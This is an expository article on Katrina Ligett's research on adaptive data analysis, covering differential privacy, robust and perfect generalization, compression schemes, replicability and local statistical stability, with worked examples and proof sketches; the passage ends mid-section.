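# Katrina Ligett's Research on Adaptive Data Analysis, Stability and Generalization

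## Why do follow-up questions to the same dataset give misleading answers?

Katrina Ligett is a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's profile *Katrina Ligett* lists her main interests as data privacy, algorithmic fairness, machine learning theory and algorithmic game theory. Since 2016 she and several co-authors have studied adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst asks a series of questions about one dataset and each question may depend on earlier answers.

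Researchers constantly use the same dataset to choose a question and to answer it. An epidemiologist, for example, checks which habits go with a disease, keeps the promising ones and fits a model to them on the same records. Every dataset contains accidental patterns that come from which people happened to be in it and would disappear in a new sample. An analyst who picks questions after seeing the data tends to pick the ones where these patterns are strongest. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe a simulation that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. He fit a regression, dropped the variables that looked insignificant, and fit it again on the rest. In the second fit he found significant relationships even when the data contained none.

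The general theory came later. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) posed the problem in the form that Ligett and most others have used since. The paper appeared at the STOC conference in 2015 and counts as the start of the field.

### The setting

A sample S consists of n independent draws from a population with an unknown probability distribution P. A *mechanism* holds the sample and answers questions, possibly with random noise. An *analyst* sees each answer before choosing the next question, and may choose it in any way. The analyst can be a person, a research community that shares a public dataset, or an algorithm. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (Ligett and Shenfeld, 2020) gives the example of gradient descent, which queries the slope at one point and uses the answer to choose the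 next point.

The questions are *linear queries*. A linear query is a function q that gives each data point a number between 0 and 1. Its value on the sample, q(S), is the average of q over the n points, and its value in the population, q(P), is the expected value of q for a new draw from the population. "What share of people smoke?" is a linear query, with q equal to 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. The error rate of a classifier is also a linear query.

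*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) defines two kinds of accuracy for a mechanism that answers k queries. The mechanism has (α, β)-*sample accuracy* if, except with probability β, every answer is within α of the query's value on the sample S. It has (α, β)-*distribution accuracy* if the same holds for the query's value in the population P. Both must hold whatever the analyst does and whatever P is. The goal is distribution accuracy. Sample accuracy alone is trivial, since the mechanism can report q(S), the query's exact value on the sample.

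### What the usual guarantee covers

For a single query, Hoeffding's inequality (a *concentration bound*) limits the chance of an unrepresentative sample:

Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2e^(−2nα²).

For k queries, we add up the k failure probabilities, a step known as the *union bound*. Setting the total equal to β gives a sufficient sample size of n = ln(2k/β) / (2α²), which grows slowly with k. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a sample of 185 people is enough for one query, and 530 is enough for a thousand.

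But the inequality only guarantees that, for a fixed q, most random samples S are representative. If the analyst chose q after learning something about S, q may be a query for which S is unrepresentative. A union bound could account for this by covering every query the analyst might have asked had the data come out differently, but the number of such queries can grow exponentially with the number of earlier answers, and the bound then becomes useless.

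### A majority vote that finds something in pure noise

Suppose a sample has 1,000 people, each with 1,001 traits, and an independent fair coin flip sets each trait to +1 or −1, so there are no real patterns to find. The analyst asks for the mean of each trait, and the mechanism reports the exact sample means. Each differs from the true mean of 0 by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, the ordinary sampling error.

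The analyst now asks one more question, the mean of a majority vote. Each person's vote is found by multiplying each of their 1,001 traits by the sign of that trait's sample mean and taking the majority of the results. For a new person, the signed traits are still fair coin flips, so the true answer is 0. On the sample, the answer is about 0.575.

1. The mean of one trait over n people is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so its absolute value averages √(2/πn), which is 0.0252 here. Multiplying by the sign makes every sample mean positive (or zero). A person in the sample therefore agrees with a given sign 51.3% of the time instead of 50%.
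2. Add up the k signed traits of one person in the sample. The sum has mean k√(2/πn) ≈ 25.3 and standard deviation of about √k ≈ 31.6.
3. The vote is +1 when this sum is positive. That happens with probability Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The mean of the vote is therefore 2Φ(√(2k/πn)) − 1, and with k = 1,001 and n = 1,000 this is 2Φ(0.798) − 1 ≈ 0.575.

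So about 79% of the sample votes +1, compared with half of the population. This error is about 18 times the ordinary sampling error. If the analyst had fixed all 1,002 questions in advance, the union bound would have kept every error below 0.15 with 95% probability. But the last question was one of 2^1001 that the analyst could have asked, and a union bound over all of those only limits the error to 1.18, for a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1.

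The example adapts one from Dwork and colleagues, who combined the signs of d normally distributed attributes into a linear model and found an average sample value of √(2d/πn), although the true value is 0. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used a majority vote to attack the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote. This final entry beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount of order √(k/n), even though its true accuracy is no better than chance.

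Each individual sign carries almost no information about the sample, and the vote works by adding up a thousand of them. When k is much smaller than n, the formula is close to (2/π)√(k/n), so keeping the error at α takes a sample of order k/α². Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give the same rate for exact averages in general, against log(k)/α² for questions that the analyst fixed beforehand. (If answers can have unlimited digits, even two questions may be too many, because the first answer can encode the whole dataset, as *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out.)

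### Why hiding individuals helps

Dwork and colleagues took their remedy from research on privacy. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-*differential privacy* if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, it is hard to tell from the output whether a particular record was in the data. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to each answer.

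Two properties make the definition suitable for adaptive analysis. Under *post-processing*, any computation on a private output that does not use the data again is just as private. So if the analyst has only seen private answers, the next question is itself a private output, however the analyst chooses it. Under *adaptive composition*, several private mechanisms run on the same data, each chosen after seeing the earlier outputs, are still private together, but with worse parameters. In the simplest version, k mechanisms with parameters (ε, δ) add up to (kε, kδ). A sharper version replaces kε with √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1), which grows only as √k for small ε, but adds an extra δ′ to the failure term.

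Hiding any one record limits overfitting. Suppose the whole interaction is private with δ = 0 and the analyst ends up with a query q. If one person in the sample is replaced by a stranger from the population and everything is run again, the probability of ending up with any particular q changes by at most a factor of e^ε. So the average value of q on a person in the data is at most e^ε times its average value on a random member of the population who was not in the data. On average, q(S) therefore exceeds q(P) by at most e^ε − 1, which is close to ε when ε is small. Jung and colleagues credit this observation to Frank McSherry as folklore. It bounds only the average error. The main result of Dwork and colleagues was a stronger *transfer theorem*, which shows that if the answers are accurate on the sample and the interaction is private, the answers are also accurate on the population with high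 probability.

If the mechanism in the majority-vote example adds normal noise with standard deviation 3/√n ≈ 0.095 to each trait mean, the signs depend mostly on the noise, and the sample mean of the final vote drops from 0.575 to about 0.20. But the noise also raises the typical error of each trait's mean from 0.03 to 0.1. Moritz Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports experiments in which noise of this size mostly neutralized the majority attack on a leaderboard.

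The example also shows how fast the dataset must grow. When the noise has standard deviation σ well above 1/√n, the quantity inside Φ is roughly √(2/π)·√k/(nσ), so keeping the last error near α requires nσ of order √k/α. But σ cannot be much larger than α, or the noise would make the answers too inaccurate. So n must be of order √k/α², which is also the rate the composition theorem gives for private noise in general.

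### How much data adaptivity costs

A simpler cure is never to use the same data twice. *Data splitting* cuts the dataset into k blocks and answers each query on a fresh one. This is valid but uses a lot of data, since a thousand queries at α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 require 1,000 blocks of 530 people each. If the analyst adapts only a few times, splitting by round needs much less data. In the example, using 500 people for the trait means and the other 500 for the vote reduces the final error to about 0.045. The rates below omit constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

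| Method | Sample size for k queries with error α |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, questions fixed in advance | log(k)/α² |
| Exact averages, adaptive questions | k/α² |
| Data splitting | k/α² |
| Private noise | √k/α² |
| Best known method since November 2026 | √k/α + 1/α² |

Answering a hundred times as many questions thus takes a hundred times the data with splitting and ten times with private noise. This comparison is asymptotic, and Jung and colleagues noted in 2019 that under the bounds known before theirs, private noise did not beat splitting until the dataset was enormous.

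In the worst case, no mechanism can avoid the √k. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first lower bounds in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), and Thomas Steinke and Ullman strengthened them to order √k/α in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014). Their attacks use fingerprinting codes, a tool from cryptography. The exception is when the set of possible data points is finite and known. Some mechanisms can then answer exponentially many queries, but their running time grows with the size of that set. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² queries.

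The dependence on α took longer to settle, and it depends on whether the mechanism must be accurate on the sample. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, report that a mechanism accurate on both the sample and the population needs √k/α² samples, while the best lower bound then known for one accurate only on the population was √k/α. They hoped to raise the second bound to match the first. For finite domains they nearly closed the corresponding gap, again for mechanisms with both kinds of accuracy. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, showed that the second bound cannot be raised that far. They built a mechanism that needs only about √k/α + 1/α² samples and verified the result in the proof assistant Lean. The two results imply that a mechanism can only get substantially below √k/α²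 by giving up sample accuracy. This matters for Ligett's work because her 2019 theorems assume sample accuracy.

The noise is also unavoidable, at least against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that for every deterministic mechanism, some such analyst can force an error above 0.1 within roughly n queries, whereas randomized mechanisms can handle about n².

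### Ordinary analysts and AI benchmarks

Ligett and Shenfeld reject the idea of forbidding adaptivity by making researchers commit to every question beforehand. "Adaptivity is not an evil to be avoided", they write, since scientists naturally use earlier findings to refine later hypotheses. On this view, the mechanism that answers the questions should stay accurate however the analyst behaves.

The theory allows for analysts who try to overfit, but most don't, so how much ordinary data reuse hurts is an empirical question. AI benchmarks are a current test case, because developers submit model after model to the same hidden test set and adjust to the scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that the record so far is fairly reassuring. When researchers collected fresh test data for well-known vision benchmarks, absolute accuracy shifted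 but relative progress mostly remained, and a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt had offered the explanation that a leaderboard only needs to track the best score so far, and that developers who react only to clear improvements learn little about the test set.

Allouah and Duchi's September 2026 paper shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria, because a model can then be "best" in many ways. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set grows only with log k, as it would without adaptivity. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must again grow with √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote, built from random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission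 that no earlier one dominated, the attacker's final entry took first place on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average. When it revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials on average. These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development causes the same problem.

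## What must an algorithm guarantee so that its output cannot be used to overfit?

Differential privacy is meant to protect people, so it may be stricter than necessary for valid statistics. In *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (2016), Cummings, Ligett and colleagues looked for properties that target overfitting directly. They started from a flaw in the usual definition of generalization, which requires only that a learned hypothesis have about the same error on the sample as in the population.

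A hypothesis can meet this requirement and still contain the whole training set. Suppose an algorithm classifies patients by a cutoff on a blood test, and the best cutoff is 5.2. The algorithm could output 5.2, then twenty zeros, then all the patient records written as digits. The extra digits change almost no predictions, so the classifier generalizes as well as before. But anyone who reads them can define a function that is 1 on the patients in the sample and 0 on everyone else, so its average is 1 on the sample and close to 0 in the population.

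### An adversary and a simulator

*Robust generalization* rules this out by adding an adversary, who sees the mechanism's output M(S) but not the sample S and tries to find a function h, with values 0 and 1, that overfits. The adversary may know the population P and has unlimited computing power. A mechanism is (α, β)-robustly generalizing if, for every population and every adversary,

Pr[ |h(S) − h(P)| ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − β.

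The probability covers the draw of the sample and the random choices of the mechanism and the adversary. The 2016 definition counts the two sources of failure separately. Later papers use this simpler form and call it *post hoc generalization*. Post-processing cannot break the property, since the adversary could have done the same processing. The output must not help anyone find a function that overfits badly, even though such functions almost always exist (for example, "is this person in S?").

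*Perfect generalization* is stronger. It compares the mechanism with a simulator that knows the population but never sees the sample. A mechanism is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if every population P has a simulator Sim(P) such that, except with probability β over the draw of S, every set E of outputs satisfies

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim(P) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with M(S) and Sim(P) swapped. The output then reveals almost nothing about this particular sample. Cummings and colleagues suggest reading this as privacy for a whole data provider, such as a hospital or a school, and not just for each person in the data.

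Perfect generalization implies robust generalization. The simulator's output is independent of the sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality a function derived from that output overfits by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−2α²n). For the real mechanism, this probability is at most 2e^(ε − 2α²n) + δ + β.

Differential privacy falls between the two when they are ranked by which problems one can solve under each guarantee. It limits the effect of one record, while perfect generalization limits the effect of the whole sample, and Bassily and colleagues had already shown that privacy implies robust generalization. A perfectly generalizing mechanism need not be private, however. For example, a mechanism could output "strange" if the first half of the records are all 1 and the second half all 0, and "normal" otherwise. A random sample is strange with probability at most 2^(−n), so a simulator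 that always outputs "normal" is almost always exactly right. But changing a single record of a strange sample always changes the output, so the mechanism is not differentially private.

### Outputs that depend on a few sample points

Two ways to guarantee robust generalization were known before 2016, privacy and short outputs. If a mechanism has only a few possible outputs, the adversary has only a few possible responses, and a union bound covers them all. Cummings and colleagues added a third, the *compression scheme*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had introduced in 1986. A compression scheme selects m of the n labelled examples and computes a hypothesis from those m alone. The hypothesis must fit the full sample as well as any hypothesis in the class does.

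An adversary who sees the hypothesis learns no more than the m selected points would show, so it is enough to bound the damage from those points:

1. Fix m positions in the sample before looking at the data. The adversary's function f depends only on the points in these positions, so the other n − m points are independent of f. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of f on them is within t of f(P), except with probability 2e^(−2(n−m)t²).
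2. The scheme actually chose the positions after looking at the data. But there are at most n^m ways to choose them, so a union bound multiplies the failure probability by at most n^m.
3. The selected points can shift the average over the whole sample by at most m/n.

Together these steps give robust generalization with

α = √( (m ln n + ln(2/β)) / (2(n − m)) ) + m/n.

For example, if an adversary gets 10 complete records from a sample of 10,000, the probability that it finds a function that overfits by more than 0.07 is at most 5%. The paper's bound has different constants but the same order, √(m log(n/β)/n).

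Compression schemes also compose adaptively. A second scheme may choose its points after seeing the first hypothesis, but the two together still just select m₁ + m₂ points, and the same bound applies to the sum. For k schemes of size m, this requires a sample of order km/α², up to logarithms. That is linear in k, as with data splitting, so the bound makes reuse safe without the savings of private noise. (Ligett and Shenfeld later derived a stability bound for compression schemes.)

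The main positive result concerns *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*, in which an unknown hypothesis from a known class labels the examples. For any population, the learner must output a hypothesis with error at most α, with probability at least 1 − β, using a number of examples polynomial in 1/α and log(1/β). Cummings and colleagues proved that every PAC-learnable class is also learnable with robust generalization, with a logarithmic increase in sample size. They used a compression scheme by Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff that keeps about d log n examples, up to smaller factors, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. The resulting error is of order √(d/n) up to logarithms, nearly the same as without an adversary. Keeping a random subset of the data would also work, but the error would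 be of order (d/n)^(1/4), so an error of 0.1 would require a sample of order 10,000d instead of 100d.

### A learner that is safe but not private

The simplest compression scheme keeps one point from the sample. Consider learning a threshold function, which labels a number 1 if it is at most some cutoff t and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps the largest positive example, x₊, and uses it as the cutoff. This labels the whole sample correctly and mislabels only new points between x₊ and t. The error exceeds α only if no sample point falls in the interval just below t that has probability α, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. With 1,000 examples, the error is below about 0.3% with 95% probability.

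Suppose the values are continuous, so no two people share one. An adversary who sees x₊ and knows t learns that the sample has a point at x₊ and none between x₊ and t. The other points are independent draws from the rest of the population. The query "is your value exactly x₊?" averages 1/n on the sample and 0 in the population, while "is your value between x₊ and t?" averages 0 on the sample and typically about 1/n in the population. Apart from ordinary sampling error, no function overfits by more than the larger of these two gaps. With n = 1,000, the adversary gains about 0.001, while the sampling error for a yes-or-no question can be 0.016.

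But x₊ is one person's actual value. If we replace that person, the probability of the output x₊ drops from 1 to 0, which violates differential privacy for every ε and every δ below 1.

No cleverer method can fix this on the real line, at least if the learner must be *proper*, meaning that it outputs a hypothesis from the class. Mark Bun, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Salil Vadhan proved in 2015 that private proper learning of thresholds over a domain X takes at least on the order of log\*|X| examples, where log\* counts how many times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. It grows extremely slowly (log\* of 2^65536 is 5), but it has no upper limit, so on an infinite domain no sample is large enough. A learner restricted to short outputs also fails. If it can output only finitely many cutoffs, we can choose two points between neighboring cutoffs, put half of the population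 at each, and place t between them. The learner then always gets one of the points wrong. Thresholds on the real line therefore separate robust generalization from privacy, which settled a question that Dwork and colleagues had left open.

Private learners do exist on a finite domain, and Ligett later helped find out how much data they need. In *Privately Learning Thresholds*, Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues (2019) reduced the best known sample size from about 2^(log\*|X|) to about (log\*|X|)^1.5. They worked on the equivalent problem of finding a value between the smallest and largest data points. Their algorithm arranges the possible values as the leaves of a binary tree, secretly picks a path from the root to a leaf, and replaces each data point with the level at which it branches off this path. There are only about log|X| levels, so each round shrinks the domain size to about its logarithm,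 and about log\*|X| rounds are enough. In *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reduced the sample size to log\*|X|, up to lower-order factors. This matches a lower bound that Noga Alon and co-authors proved in 2019, which holds even for improper learners. For other classes, *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) reports nearly matching bounds when the VC dimension is one, but a wide gap in general.

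### Converting between privacy and perfect generalization

Any perfectly generalizing algorithm can be converted into a differentially private one with little loss. The new algorithm draws n records from the dataset with replacement and runs the original on this sample. If the original is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing, with ε at most ln 2 and β below 1/(2e), the new algorithm is (4ε, 16δ + 2β)-differentially private.

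The proof treats the dataset as a population, so two datasets that differ in one record each have their own simulator. A resample misses the differing record with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, about 1/e, so at least one resample is typical for both datasets. The algorithm's output on that resample is close to both simulators, so the simulators must be close to each other. The conversion also preserves accuracy in *agnostic learning*, where labels can be arbitrary and the learner only has to come within α of the best hypothesis in the class. A perfectly generalizing proper agnostic learner for thresholds on the real line therefore cannot exist either.

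The reverse direction weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with √n. Cummings and colleagues proved that an (ε, 0)-private algorithm with a finite set R of possible outputs is (β, ε√(2n ln(2|R|/β)), 0)-perfectly generalizing. Replacing one sample with an unrelated one can change all n records, and each change shifts the log-probability of an output by at most ε. In the worst case the shifts add up to nε, but for random samples they mostly cancel and leave a total of order ε√n.

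This factor of √n is necessary. For example, a private algorithm could take n fair coin flips, add noise of scale 1/(nε) to the share of heads, and report whether the result is above one half. The share of heads is typically about 1/√n above or below one half, which is ε√n times the noise scale. The usual answer on a typical sample with more heads is therefore less likely on one with more tails, by a factor exponential in ε√n. When ε√n is large, no single simulator can be close to the algorithm's output distribution on both samples.

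A learner can still achieve perfect generalization for any finite class H by picking a hypothesis at random, where the probability of picking a hypothesis falls exponentially as its error on the sample rises. A sample of order (ln(2|H|/β))³/(ε²α²) is enough, where β covers both kinds of failure. For 1,000 hypotheses with α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 119,000 examples even without its constant factor, while 530 are enough to estimate every hypothesis's error to within 0.1.

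### Safe algorithms that are unsafe together

A serious weakness of robust generalization is that several algorithms can each have it and still together reveal the entire sample. Cummings and colleagues had warned that, unlike privacy, short outputs and compression schemes, it might not survive adaptive composition. Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* that it does not.

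Their counterexample exploits the order of the records. A function's average over the sample does not depend on this order, so an algorithm can use the order as a secret key. Take a sample of n = 1,000,000 records, each about 100 random bits long, so that repeats are very unlikely.

1. The first algorithm publishes the first 1,000 records. This is a small part of the sample, and by the compression bound above an adversary can overfit by at most 0.084, with 95% probability.
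2. The second algorithm turns the order of the first 1,000 records into a number between 0 and 1000! − 1. It writes the next 25 records as another number, adds the two modulo 1000!, and publishes the result. Since every order is equally likely, the result is uniformly random and independent of which records are in the sample. On its own it is useless to an adversary.
3. But anyone who also has the first algorithm's output knows the order, can subtract the key, and obtains the next 25 records.
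4. The third algorithm uses the order of the first 1,025 records to encrypt the next batch, and so on. Each batch extends the known part by 2.5%, so about 280 of these algorithms reveal all million records.

The adversary can now use the function that is 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere, which overfits almost completely. In general, the number of algorithms needed grows only with log n. If the adversary must run in polynomial time, two algorithms are enough under standard cryptographic assumptions, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short key to cover all the remaining records.

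Nobody would publish encrypted records by accident, so the example has little bearing on ordinary data analysis. But it shows that checking each step for robust generalization is not enough to certify a long analysis, and that the steps need a stronger property that composes.

Nissim and colleagues also proved that any mechanism needs about √k/α² samples to generalize robustly and answer k adaptive queries accurately. The 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues answers the queries accurately with fewer samples, so it cannot always generalize robustly.

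Perfect generalization composes adaptively, though the proof took several attempts. Raef Bassily and Adam Smith found an error in an early version of the 2016 paper's argument, and the final version relies on a theorem by Bassily and Yoav Freund. In *Replicable Composition*, Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) found and repaired a flaw in how that theorem's proof handled adaptivity, and extended the theorem to algorithms with different parameters. For small parameters, k algorithms with parameters ε₁, …, εₖ have a combined parameter of √(ε₁² + … + εₖ²), up to logarithmic factors, much as in differential privacy.

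### The link to replicability

Researchers have since used perfect generalization to connect privacy with *replicability*, a property that Russell Impagliazzo and co-authors introduced in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same population, with the same internal random bits, give exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. A second laboratory could then check a result by collecting new data and reusing the first laboratory's random bits.

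*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to convert a perfectly generalizing algorithm into a replicable one when the set of outputs is finite, although replicability looks much stronger than perfect generalization, which only requires similar output distributions. The two laboratories share a random list of candidate outputs, each paired with a random height between 0 and 1. Each laboratory takes the first candidate whose height is below the probability that the algorithm gives this output on that laboratory's data. If the two distributions are close, both laboratories usually choose the same candidate. This turns a (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing algorithm into a 4(β + 2ε + δ)-replicable one. Replicable algorithms can also be converted into perfectly generalizing or private ones, and for fixed ε these conversions increase the number of samples needed by only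 logarithmic factors.

Converting a private algorithm that uses n samples into a perfectly generalizing or replicable one takes about n² samples. The first step is to run the private algorithm on n records chosen at random from about n². Each record then has only about a 1/n chance of being used, which reduces the privacy parameter enough to cancel the square-root loss from 2016. The conversion also answered the 2016 paper's open question about privacy with δ > 0, for tasks with finitely many outputs. The quadratic increase is unavoidable in general, because estimating the biases of d coins takes about √d samples with privacy and about d with perfect generalization or replicability.

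The equivalence applies to how much data the algorithms need, but not to how long they take to run. Bun and colleagues describe a task in which the data are random encryptions of one unknown bit, and the algorithm must output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick one of the encryptions and re-randomize it. An efficient replicable algorithm would have to choose one standard encryption for each bit, and anyone could then decrypt a message by comparing it with the two standards.

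They left open how much data it takes to solve k problems replicably when each alone takes n samples. Banihashem and colleagues showed that about nk samples are enough if all the problems are fixed in advance. Their proof converts each algorithm to a perfectly generalizing one, composes these, and converts the result back to a replicable algorithm. If each problem may depend on earlier answers, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of nk². Each algorithm must then produce its output before the next problem is known, so the chances of a mismatch between the two runs add up. Differential privacy has no such gap, since its composition theorem gives the same bound whether or not the analyst adapts.

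## What stability condition is both necessary and sufficient?

Robust generalization is too weak for adaptive analysis, because several robustly generalizing algorithms can together reveal the whole sample. Differential privacy is stricter than accuracy requires, since it rules out even the harmless threshold learner that publishes one record. Ligett and Shenfeld looked for the weakest condition that still keeps adaptive answers accurate. They proposed *local statistical stability* (LSS) and proved it sufficient and, in a slightly looser form, necessary for mechanisms that are accurate on the sample.

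### How much an answer reveals about one record

Suppose you know the population P but not the sample, and you pick one record from the sample at random. Before any answer, this record equals x with probability P(x). After the mechanism answers r, the probability becomes P(x | r), the posterior. The *stability loss* of r is the statistical distance between these two distributions:

ℓ(r) = Σ max(P(x | r) − P(x), 0) = ½ Σ |P(x | r) − P(x)|,

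where the sums run over all possible records x. The loss is 0 if the answer reveals nothing about a random record, and it is never more than 1.

If the sample is 100 fair coin flips and the mechanism reports 60 heads, a random flip from the sample is heads with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the loss is 0.10. In a second example, the sample has 100 distinct records from a uniform population of 10,000, and the mechanism releases them all. The probability of drawing each released record rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the loss is 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99.

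A mechanism is (ε, δ)-LSS if every set R of possible answers satisfies

Pr[r ∈ R] · (ℓ(R) − ε) ≤ δ,

where ℓ(R) is the average loss of the answers in R. The left side is largest when R contains exactly the answers with a loss above ε, so the condition limits the average excess over ε. It follows that a loss above 2ε has probability less than δ/ε. When there are several queries, r stands for the whole list of answers. Post-processing cannot make a mechanism less stable.

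Reporting the exact number of heads in 100 coin flips is (0.1, 0.001)-LSS, because results far from 50 are rare. But it adds no noise, so it is not differentially private for any ε and any δ below 1.

### Why stable answers stay accurate

After seeing r, the analyst chooses a new query q with values between −Δ and Δ. Given r, the expected average of q on the sample is Σ P(x | r)q(x), while its population value is Σ P(x)q(x). These differ by at most 2Δ·ℓ(r), so a small loss limits overfitting on average. But the average error can be small even when large errors occur, either because they are rare or because errors in opposite directions cancel.

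Ligett and Shenfeld used the *monitor argument* of Bassily and colleagues to get a guarantee with high probability. Their theorem is that a mechanism is (α, β)-distribution accurate if it is (α/8Δ, α²β/4800Δ²)-LSS and (α/8, αβ/600Δ)-sample accurate. Suppose the theorem is false, and let 1/β be a whole number (otherwise the constants change slightly).

1. Imagine 1/β independent runs, each with a new sample and the same analyst. In each run, with probability above β, some answer is more than α away from the population value.
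2. A monitor who knows P reports the query and answer with the largest error in any run. If the answer is too high, the monitor flips the signs of both query and answer, so that errors cannot cancel. With probability above 1 − 1/e, at least one run has an error above α. The average reported error is therefore more than 0.6321α.
3. Part of this error is the distance between the answer and the query's value on the sample. It is at most α/8 unless sample accuracy fails in one of the runs, which has probability at most α/600Δ and costs at most 2Δ. The average is at most α/8 + α/300.
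4. The rest is the gap between sample and population. The probability that any run has a loss above α/4Δ is less than α/600Δ, so the average gap is at most 2Δ(α/4Δ + α/600Δ) = α/2 + α/300.
5. The two parts add up to less than 0.6317α, which contradicts step 2.

The proof works because repeating the experiment multiplies δ by the number of runs but leaves ε unchanged. Ligett and Shenfeld suspect that a condition whose ε also grows with independent repetitions cannot give high-probability guarantees. Limits on the mutual information between sample and output, for example, generally control only the expected error.

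The theorem's constants greatly increase the sample size it requires. For the query that is 1 for heads and −1 for tails, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the theorem requires (0.025, 4×10⁻⁷)-LSS. The exact count satisfies this only with about 5,400 or more coin flips, while Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with 185.

### A query that exploits unstable answers

For the other direction, Ligett and Shenfeld constructed the *loss assessment query*, the next query that overfits most. It equals Δ on every point that the answer made less likely and −Δ on all others. Its population value exceeds its posterior value by 2Δ·ℓ(r), the largest gap possible for a query with values between −Δ and Δ.

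In the coin example with Δ = 1, the query is −1 for heads and 1 for tails. It averages 0 in the population and −0.2 on the sample, a gap of 0.2. If the mechanism has released all 100 records in the sample, the query is −1 on those records and 1 on the other 9,900, so the gap is 1.98.

By the theorem, if the answers to k queries are not (α/Δ, β)-LSS, the mechanism cannot answer k + 1 queries with both (α/5, αβ/5Δ)-sample accuracy and (α/5, αβ/5Δ)-distribution accuracy. The proof again uses 1/β imagined runs, but now the monitor picks the run with the largest loss and asks the loss assessment query there. The average gap between that query's values on the sample and on the population is then more than 1.26α. A mechanism with both kinds of accuracy would have to give one answer close to both values, which is possible only if the average gap is at most 1.2α.

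### How close the two conditions are

The two theorems have the same form but very different parameters. For Δ = 1, a mechanism whose answers are within 0.02 of both the sample and population values, except with probability 0.001, must be (0.1, 0.05)-LSS on all but its last query. The sufficiency theorem requires (0.0025, 8×10⁻¹¹)-LSS to guarantee distribution accuracy at that level. A mechanism between these two levels of stability may or may not be accurate.

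The equivalence also requires sample accuracy, because LSS is not necessary for distribution accuracy alone. Suppose a mechanism splits the data in half and answers one query on each half. If answers can have unlimited digits, the first answer can encode every record in its half, with a stability loss of about 0.5 for a large population. The second answer is still accurate for the population because it comes from data the first answer didn't use.

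The equivalence also covers only bounded linear queries, and it concerns the worst possible next query. Constructing that query requires knowing the population and computing the posterior, which ordinary analysts cannot do, so an unstable mechanism can be harmless in practice.

### Where LSS stands among other conditions

Several older conditions imply LSS. *Max-information*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares the real pair of sample and answer, (S, r), with a pair (S′, r) in which S′ is a fresh, independent sample. For every set B of such pairs, it requires

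Pr[(S, r) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(S′, r) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same with the two pairs swapped. *Typical stability*, from Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund, applies the inequality of differential privacy to two independent samples instead of two neighboring datasets, and lets it fail for a small share of sample pairs. It is a close relative of perfect generalization.

Ligett and Shenfeld connected these conditions to LSS through *local max-information*, which replaces the sample S in the definition above with one random record from it. Max-information and typical stability both imply local max-information, and so does differential privacy if the records are independent. Local max-information with parameters δ ≤ ε ≤ 1/3 implies (e^ε − 1 + ε, δ/ε)-LSS, where the first parameter is roughly 2ε.

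Compression directly implies LSS. If the output depends on only m selected records out of n, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-LSS for any ε above 11√(m ln(2n/δ)/n), provided m is at most n/(9 ln(2n/δ)). The bound can be very loose because it has to cover schemes that choose records by looking at all the data. For one record out of 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 0.42, but if the mechanism picks the record at random, the true loss is at most 0.0001.

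Two examples show that LSS is strictly weaker than these information conditions.

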